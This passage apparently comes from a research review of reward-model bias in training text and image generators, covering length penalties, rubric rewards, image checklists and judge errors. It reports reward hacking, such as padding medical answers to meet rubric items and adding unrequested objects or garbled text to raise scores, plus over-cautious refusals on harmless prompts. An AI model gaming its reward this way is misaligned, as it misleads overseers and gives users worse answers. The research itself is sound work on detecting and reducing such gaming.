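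MIRA suits images well because it doesn't require a definition of polish. But it can only keep the generator close to its usual output, so it won't help if the generator already makes attractive pictures when asked for unattractive ones.

### When a correction moves the bias

Correcting the score for one feature can leave a generator free to exploit another. *Reward Bias Substitution*, which shares several authors with the work on direction removal, calls this bias substitution and demonstrates it with a length penalty.

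The team trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for 600 steps with the Skywork Llama scorer, subtracting λ points from the score for every 100 tokens. They did four training runs for each of three values of λ. They then tested the models on MMLU's multiple-choice questions and on TriviaQA, where the models had to write their own answers to general-knowledge questions and state how likely each answer was to be right.

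| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

(Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy.)

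The strongest penalty shortened answers by 17%, as intended. It also made the model wrong more often on TriviaQA and slightly more confident. Training without the penalty caused neither change, so the penalty was responsible. MMLU accuracy held steady, so a team checking only length and MMLU would have judged the correction a success.

According to the team, the generator became more confident because the length penalty discouraged hedging, which takes extra words, and because the scorer already gave confident answers higher scores. This fits what Fein and colleagues found about the same scorer, but the experiment doesn't prove it. Confidence rose by only four points while accuracy fell by fifteen, and the team didn't measure whether the scorer's bias towards confidence caused either change. The penalty may have damaged the model's answers more directly.

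The size of the effect is also uncertain. The 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 0.29 to 0.52, and the experiment used one generator and one scorer. The penalty at that setting was also severe. Saving 34 tokens adds 2.7 points to an answer's score, and a lead of that size corresponds to a 94% chance of being preferred under the Bradley–Terry formula. The penalty had little length growth to correct, perhaps because the team cut answers off at 256 tokens during training.

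Other evidence supports this but isn't conclusive. The paper cites an earlier study in which generators trained with a length penalty still got worse late in training, this time through over-cautious refusals. It also examines 14,375 chatbot replies to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't. A length penalty could therefore favour flattery, although flattery didn't change significantly in the training experiment.

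### Why fixed benchmarks can't reveal it

The paper proves that no test on a fixed set of answers can reliably distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer. The proof uses an example in which each output has three features: length, confidence and quality. Only quality matters, but the scorer adds up all three, and the correction removes length from the sum. In the benchmark, the three features are unrelated.

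In the generator's own outputs, they may be related. Training that rewarded length also raised whatever tends to accompany length in those outputs, so removing the reward for length reverses this. If all the features have a variance of 1 and β is the strength of the KL penalty, the correction changes average confidence and quality by

$$\Delta_{\text{confidence}} = -\frac{\rho_{\text{length, confidence}}}{\beta} \qquad \Delta_{\text{quality}} = -\frac{\rho_{\text{length, quality}}}{\beta}$$

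where each ρ is a correlation in the generator's outputs before training. With β = 1, four generators could give these results:

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Better, but confidence shifts |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Bias substitution |
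| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

All four rows use the same scorer, correction and benchmark, so their benchmark results are identical. If a generator's longer answers tend to be more hedged, the first correlation is negative and the correction raises confidence, as happened in the experiment.

Benchmarks that count only which answer scores higher also don't measure the spread of the scores, which affects training. Halving every score leaves all the rankings unchanged, but in training it has the same effect as doubling β. A correction that changes the spread therefore changes how strongly training optimises for the score.

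The theorem shows that a benchmark can't guarantee success, which is weaker than showing that benchmarks are useless. The paper cites an experiment in which RewardBench accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with results from best-of-n selection and 0.61 with those from reinforcement learning. The proof depends on the benchmark's answers differing from the generator's. With enough of the generator's own answers, testers could estimate the effect of training by giving high-scoring answers more weight, as long as training doesn't lead to answers that the generator rarely produced before.

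### Thirty published remedies

The team reviewed 30 published remedies for bias in preference learning and found that none had enough evidence to establish success. Five showed a fall in quality in at least one setting. Two of those five verdicts come from the team's own re-tests, including the one on direction removal, which is based on its poor result with the Allen Institute's scorer. For another twelve remedies, the papers reported better generators but didn't check enough other features to rule out substitution. For the remaining thirteen, the papers gave no clear measure of how the correction affected a generator's quality.

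The review includes two of the data remedies. Crome is among the twelve; it improved chat results but raised the refusal rate on harmless prompts by 0.1 to 0.7 points. The reweighting method from *Patterning in Practice* is among the thirteen because the paper never trained a generator with the new scorer.

This standard is demanding, and a remedy may work without meeting it. The paper acknowledges that no study could check every feature. In practice, it recommends only that researchers use the corrected scorer to select or train outputs from at least two different generators, then report correctness along with changes in length, confidence and flattery. *BiasReducer* partly follows this advice by measuring length and flattery after training, but it doesn't measure confidence or factual accuracy.

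### Does the argument cover image scorers?

The proof uses only a score, a generator and some measurable features, so it is not specific to text. *Reward Bias Substitution* presents it as covering any reward that is a single number. The formulas do assume training with a KL penalty, and some image methods follow the score's gradient without one. Omitting the penalty seems unlikely to reduce the risk of substitution, because the penalty keeps the generator near its starting point. However, all of the paper's experiments are on text, so they do not measure how often substitution happens with images.

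Shen and colleagues found with SRPO that removing HPSv2.1's general preferences made the trained generator's images more realistic. But the images' score from a newer aesthetic predictor also rose from 5.87 to 6.19, more than with any other training method tested, so the generator may have exchanged one kind of polish for another. If so, the exchange did little visible harm, since people liked the images and the GenEval score barely changed.

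Hong and colleagues' artefact penalty also corrected one fault in an image reward without making the images match their prompts any worse.

Of the image remedies, the attractiveness correction for faces is the most vulnerable to the argument. Mannering and colleagues checked only the correlation with attractiveness that it targets, and only on fixed sets of images. Since training on the uncorrected scores also changed the age and gender of the faces, a corrected score might still reward youth or smooth skin directly. Testing this would require training a generator on the corrected score and recording the age, gender and skin texture of the faces it produces, and whether they match their prompts.

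## Scoring correctness separately

Even after developers correct a preference score for style, it is still a single number, so enough polish of some other kind can offset an error. Developers can avoid this by testing correctness separately and limiting how much polish can raise the score of an output that fails the test. The simplest tests are for text, where a program can sometimes check whether an answer is right.

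### Answers that a program can check

A program can check the final answer to a maths problem against a known one, or run submitted code on inputs with known correct outputs (unit tests). The result is a verifiable reward, typically 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, regardless of how long, well formatted or confidently worded the solution is.

These tests can miss errors. A solution can reach the right number through faulty reasoning, and code can pass every test but fail on an untested input. Training can still change the length of answers, as Li and colleagues found on MATH500, but a wrong answer gets no reward however long it is.

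Most questions that people put to chatbots have no answer key. For these, developers use rubrics, which are lists of criteria written for one prompt. A language model acts as judge and marks each criterion as met or not. If criterion i has weight wᵢ, and gᵢ is 1 when the judge marks it as met and 0 otherwise, the reward is usually a weighted average:

$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,g_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Developers can read a rubric-based reward item by item, unlike an ordinary preference score. But it only covers what the rubric's writers thought to include.

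### Rubrics that reward inclusion

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) sorted 12,956 medical rubric items by what the judge had to look for. Items that reward an answer for including something, such as three symptoms or a disclaimer, accounted for 90.2% of the weight. Items about errors or unwanted content accounted for 8.6%, and less than half of that went to checking whether statements were true.

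The team trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on such rubrics, and its medical answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Three leading language models compared answers from before and after training. They chose the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but the original model's answer on 78.4% when judging without it. The table shows their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

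| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Factual correctness fell partly because the judges were instructed to count false claims, which put long answers at a disadvantage. As answers to a given prompt met more of the "includes" items, they contained more false claims, but the share of claims that were false hardly changed. The longer answers were probably about as reliable sentence by sentence, but had more sentences that could be wrong.

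Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the imbalance in the rubrics caused the extra length, but they don't claim to have shown it. During training, meeting "includes" items correlated with length at 0.53, while meeting the items about errors did not correlate with it. This fits their explanation, but they didn't test it by training a model on a more balanced rubric.

### When easy items pay for a missed one

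*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes the problem to the weighted average itself. If a medical rubric has ten equally weighted items, an answer that omits the urgent referral but meets the other nine scores 0.9, while an answer that gives the referral but misses two other items scores 0.8.

To test how much the reward depended on key advice, the team edited an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming a medical item without discussing it raised the average reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

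The proposed remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five weighted groups, and an answer earns a group's weight only if it meets every criterion in that group. Each group also has a failure clause that cancels the credit if the answer makes a specified error, such as delaying urgent care. With this reward, naming an item raised the score by 2.2 points, and deleting the key advice lowered it by 2.2.

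The team trained Qwen3-4B with both rewards. In the table, coverage is the score on ordinary rubric items, and appropriateness is the score on doctor-written criteria that the team kept out of training. A language model judged both.

| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted average | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

After training on the weighted average, the model answered "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case, one of which was that the advice to seek care should not be buried in the text. Length alone doesn't explain the failures, since cutting answers by 42% left appropriateness unchanged.

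ProRubric recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness lost. Having the judge score the whole list at once, without groups, recovered about the same share, nearly 40%. The experiment is therefore better evidence against adding up separate items than for ProRubric's grouping. Even with ProRubric, the model gave less appropriate answers than before training.

The damage also depended on the subject. In writing and dialogue, judges without a rubric preferred the model trained on the weighted average to the untrained one.

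Other remedies still average the scores across criteria but change the list of criteria. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random subset at each training step. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty criteria before training starts.

### Turning an image prompt into a checklist

An image prompt lists much of what a correct image should contain, so a language model can turn it into a checklist. *Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses yes-or-no questions and records which ones depend on others. If the answer to one is no, every question that depends on it also counts as no.

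They give the example of "a red cat sitting on a blue chair", which becomes five questions. Suppose one generator makes a beautifully lit picture of a red dog on a blue chair, and another makes a dull picture of a red cat on a grey chair. A judge that answers each question separately might accept the dog's colour and position as the cat's. The table shows the judge's answers for the dog picture without and with the dependency rule.

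| Question | Depends on | Dog, separate questions | Dog, with dependencies | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Is there a cat? | – | No | No | Yes |
| 2. Is the cat red? | 1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 3. Is there a chair? | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4. Is the chair blue? | 3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 5. Is the cat sitting on the chair? | 1 and 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Share of yes answers | | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Now add a preference score of 0.9 for the dog picture and 0.3 for the cat picture. A pass-or-fail gate could count the preference score only if all the requested objects are present. Writing s for the checklist score, p for the preference score and g for the gate (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail), the two rewards are

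$$R_{\text{sum}} = s + p \qquad R_{\text{gate}} = s + g\,p$$

| Reward | Dog picture | Cat picture |
|---|---|---|
| Sum, separate questions | 0.8 + 0.9 = 1.7 | 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 |
| Sum, with dependencies | 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3 | 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 |
| Gate, with dependencies | 0.4 + 0 = 0.4 | 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 |

The dependency rule narrows the dog picture's lead, but only the gate puts the cat picture first. Ban and colleagues' method uses a sum, so enough attractiveness can still make up for a missing cat.

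A gate that required every detail would be too strict for long prompts. Their benchmark has 310 difficult prompts from real users, with about 30 questions each, and the best of 11 commercial generators satisfied 85.5% of the questions. If failures were independent, fewer than one in 100 of its images would pass all 30, which would leave a generator little to learn from.

### Training on the checklist

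During training, the generator makes a group of images for each prompt. Ban and colleagues standardise each reward within the group by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, then add the results. This stops a reward with a wide range from dominating the sum. They compared training on the checklist plus PickScore with training on preference scorers alone. The table shows the share of questions on their benchmark that each generator satisfied.

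| Training reward | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | FLUX.1-dev |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.328 | 0.446 |
| PickScore | 0.353 | 0.463 |
| HPSv3 | 0.281 | 0.468 |
| ImageReward | 0.331 | 0.425 |
| Four preference scorers combined | 0.322 | 0.461 |
| PickScore and checklist | 0.405 | 0.529 |

Preference scores alone had mixed effects on faithfulness to the prompt, and combining four of them didn't help. Adding the checklist gave a clear gain with both generators. The benchmark favours this method because the benchmark's questions come from the same procedure as the training questions. On DPG-Bench, an older test with other prompts, the gains over the untrained generators were smaller, at 2.1 and 3.3 percentage points.

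The combined reward achieved this gain without reducing polish. For FLUX.1-dev, the average PickScore rose by 3.5% with the combined reward and fell by 2.5% with the checklist alone. In a human study of the Stable Diffusion versions, people preferred the combined version to the HPSv3 version in 63.0% of comparisons, to the PickScore version in 56.2%, and to the untrained generator in only 55.9%.

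Standardising the rewards seems to have mattered less than the checklist. The standardised version beat a plain weighted sum in only 51.3% of comparisons. Removing the dependencies had a larger effect, since the version without them won 45.8% of comparisons with the full method.

### Rules learned from preferences

A checklist for each prompt leaves out qualities that the prompt doesn't mention. Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRubric-T2I*, instead learn one list of about 20 rules for all prompts, using only 256 preference pairs. A vision-language model explains why people preferred the winning image in each pair, and the method turns these explanations into candidate rules. A judge then estimates the probability pⱼ that an image satisfies each rule, and the score is a weighted sum:

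$$s(x,c) = \sum_j w_j\,p_j(x,c)$$

The method fits the weights to the human choices using a logistic loss and a penalty that sets the weights of unhelpful rules to zero. Over ten rounds, it adds rules based on pairs that the current rules rank wrongly.

An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL judge using rules learned from HPSv3's data matched people's choices on 62.5% of the image pairs in Multimodal RewardBench 2, compared with 59.4% for HPSv3 and 57.4% for PickScore. On HPSv3's own test set, HPSv3 scored 74.0% and the judge scored 63.9%.

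The rules also worked better as a training reward. The table shows how well Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium followed instructions on two benchmarks, each with short and long prompts.

| Training reward | TIIF, short | TIIF, long | UniGenBench++, short | UniGenBench++, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.3 | 62.7 | 61.0 | 64.0 |
| HPSv3 | 68.8 | 64.3 | 58.8 | 62.6 |
| Rules from HPSv3's data | 71.6 | 67.9 | 62.7 | 66.9 |
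| PickScore | 68.3 | 66.1 | 61.0 | 64.4 |
| Rules from PickScore's data | 70.8 | 69.0 | 62.4 | 67.7 |

In one example, the prompt described a chef's hat hidden behind a snowball. The generator trained on HPSv3 added a person who wasn't in the prompt, and HPSv3 still gave the picture a high score.

Some of the improvement may come from the judge, which is a newer model than the one HPSv3 is built on. When Gemini 3 Flash was the judge, it scored 71.4% on Multimodal RewardBench 2 with the best rules, hardly more than the 70.8% it scored by comparing the images directly.

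This method makes the preference score readable, but it doesn't separate correctness from polish. The rules are features in a Bradley–Terry loss, so their weights reflect whatever won in the training pairs. In the list learned from HPSv3's data with the smaller judge, the highest-weighted rule (1.52) concerns sophisticated lighting and colour. Three rules against leaving out requested subjects or objects have weights of 0.50, 0.10 and 0.02. Under another rule, weighted 0.76, the judge should "prioritize compositional impact and atmospheric depth over literal semantic accuracy" when the picture looks much better.

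The lists of rules also vary with the data and the judge. One list, learned from PickScore's data with a larger judge, includes a rule that sharpness and lighting must not make up for an inaccurate subject. Because the rules are in plain language, a developer could find and delete the ones that favour polish, which is impossible with HPSv3's single score.

### Unwanted additions and known tricks

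Image checklists can have the same fault as medical rubrics, because most of their questions are about what an image includes. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* gives the example of a prompt for toys that appear only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea. A generator trained on both a checklist and a scorer such as PickScore also put a solid wooden horse on the table. The paper suggests that such additions make the requested idea easier for a judge to recognise.

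The paper therefore adds a second checklist for unwanted content, which always includes whether the image is free of prominent objects that the prompt didn't request. This would unfairly penalise images for a prompt such as "cat in red moccasins", which leaves the setting open, so a language model first labels each prompt as strict, neutral or open. Only strict prompts, about 31% of the training set, use the second checklist. Two of the authors also labelled 400 prompts, and in 89.5% of cases they agreed with the model on whether the prompt was strict.

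The team then looked at 205 failures of the trained generator and found two recurring tricks that raised the preference score. It added garbled text, and it made pictures photographic when the prompt specified another style. The team built a detector for each and used it as a veto. If z is an image's standardised preference score, and v is 1 when a detector finds one of these faults, the preference part of the reward becomes

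$$\bar z = z - v\max(z, 0)$$

If an image has garbled text, a preference score of 1.5 drops to 0, but a score of −0.4 stays the same. An image without garbled text gets no bonus, so the generator can't earn reward just by passing the detector's check.

The team trained FLUX.2-dev, a 32-billion-parameter image generator, with these rewards. The table shows how often Gemini 3.5 Flash preferred the trained generator's image to the original's. The first column of results uses the team's own preference scorer, trained on about 5 million votes, and the second uses PickScore.

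| Training reward | Team's scorer | PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| Preference alone | 50.7% | 46.1% |
| Preference and required content | 58.9% | 57.7% |
| The same, with unwanted additions | 64.2% | 58.1% |
| The same, with vetoes | 63.5% | 57.1% |
| The same, with detectors as an added term | 52.6% | 41.9% |
| Average of the third and fourth generators' weights | 66.0% | 62.6% |

Training on the preference score alone gave little or no improvement, and images became less faithful to their prompts as training went on. The checklist for required content could not replace the preference score, since it won only 36.6% of comparisons when used alone.

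The evidence for the second checklist is less consistent. It added 5.3 points with the team's scorer but only 0.4 with PickScore. When GPT-5.4 was the judge, it added only 0.4 points with the team's scorer but 7.4 with PickScore. The vetoes didn't raise the overall win rate, though they did far better than adding the detectors' results to the reward. The team ran each version once and reported the best of five checkpoints, so differences of a point or two mean little.

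Real users also preferred the result. On Arena's leaderboard, FLUX.2-dev rose from 1,133 to 1,202 points, which implies the final version would win about 60% of comparisons with the original. But leaderboard votes measure overall preference, and the faces study showed how much attractiveness alone can affect such a ranking. Neither the votes nor the win rates measure how much of the gain came from correctness.

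The combined reward still adds the preference score to the checklist score for required content, so a good-looking picture of a dog can win when the prompt asks for a cat, unless a veto applies. Yuanhao Ban and Cho-Jui Hsieh co-wrote all three image papers, so replication by another group would be useful.

### What can be checked in each medium

Correctness tests are more reliable for text than for images, but only for some tasks. If a task has a known answer or a unit test, no one has to judge whether a solution passes. Whether an open-ended answer is true often depends on facts that are in neither the question nor the answer, so the judge has to know them or look them up.

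For images, the prompt and the picture usually contain everything needed to check whether the picture shows what the user requested. The check is difficult to automate because programs that detect objects and read text in a picture rely on trained networks that make mistakes. A checklist based on the prompt can also miss malformed objects, because few prompts specify details such as five fingers on each hand. The object detector that Hong and colleagues used as a reward can miss them too. Detecting malformed objects requires a separate test, such as their artefact penalty.

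*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* added a reward for spelling because its second generator, Ideogram 4, became much worse at drawing text during training. A model transcribes the text in the image without seeing the prompt. Each requested phrase then earns 0.5 for an exact match, up to 0.3 for similar spelling and up to 0.2 for the share of its words that appear. A nearly correct sign therefore earns partial credit, unlike code that fails a unit test, which usually earns none.

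### Errors by the judges

For both text and images, weak judges tend to mark criteria as met too often. Mahmoud and colleagues compared several text judges with the majority verdict of three leading models. The table shows each judge's errors as a share of all criteria.

| Judge | Wrong yes, medicine | Wrong no, medicine | Wrong yes, science | Wrong no, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
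| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 6.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 1.0% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

Training makes a judge's wrong yes answers more common, because they earn reward. In medical training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, among the criteria that the model was newly credited with meeting, the share that all three leading models rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common mistake was to give full credit when an answer met only one part of a criterion.

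For images, Ban and colleagues had a person answer 1,810 checklist questions, and about 70% of the answers were yes. Qwen3.5-27B, the judge they used in training, was right 91.9% of the time. Qwen3-VL-32B recognised 99% of the details that were present but also marked about half of the missing ones as present. The images came from a generator that hadn't been trained against these judges, so errors could be more frequent after training, as they were for text.

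Such errors matter more for a gate than for a sum. If a judge is right 91.9% of the time and its errors are independent, it answers all 18 questions on a typical training prompt correctly for only about 22% of images. One wrong answer changes a checklist average by about 0.06, or somewhat more if other questions depend on it, but it can reverse the result of a gate that requires every detail. A gate is safer when it covers only a few essentials that the judge can recognise reliably, such as whether the image contains a cat.
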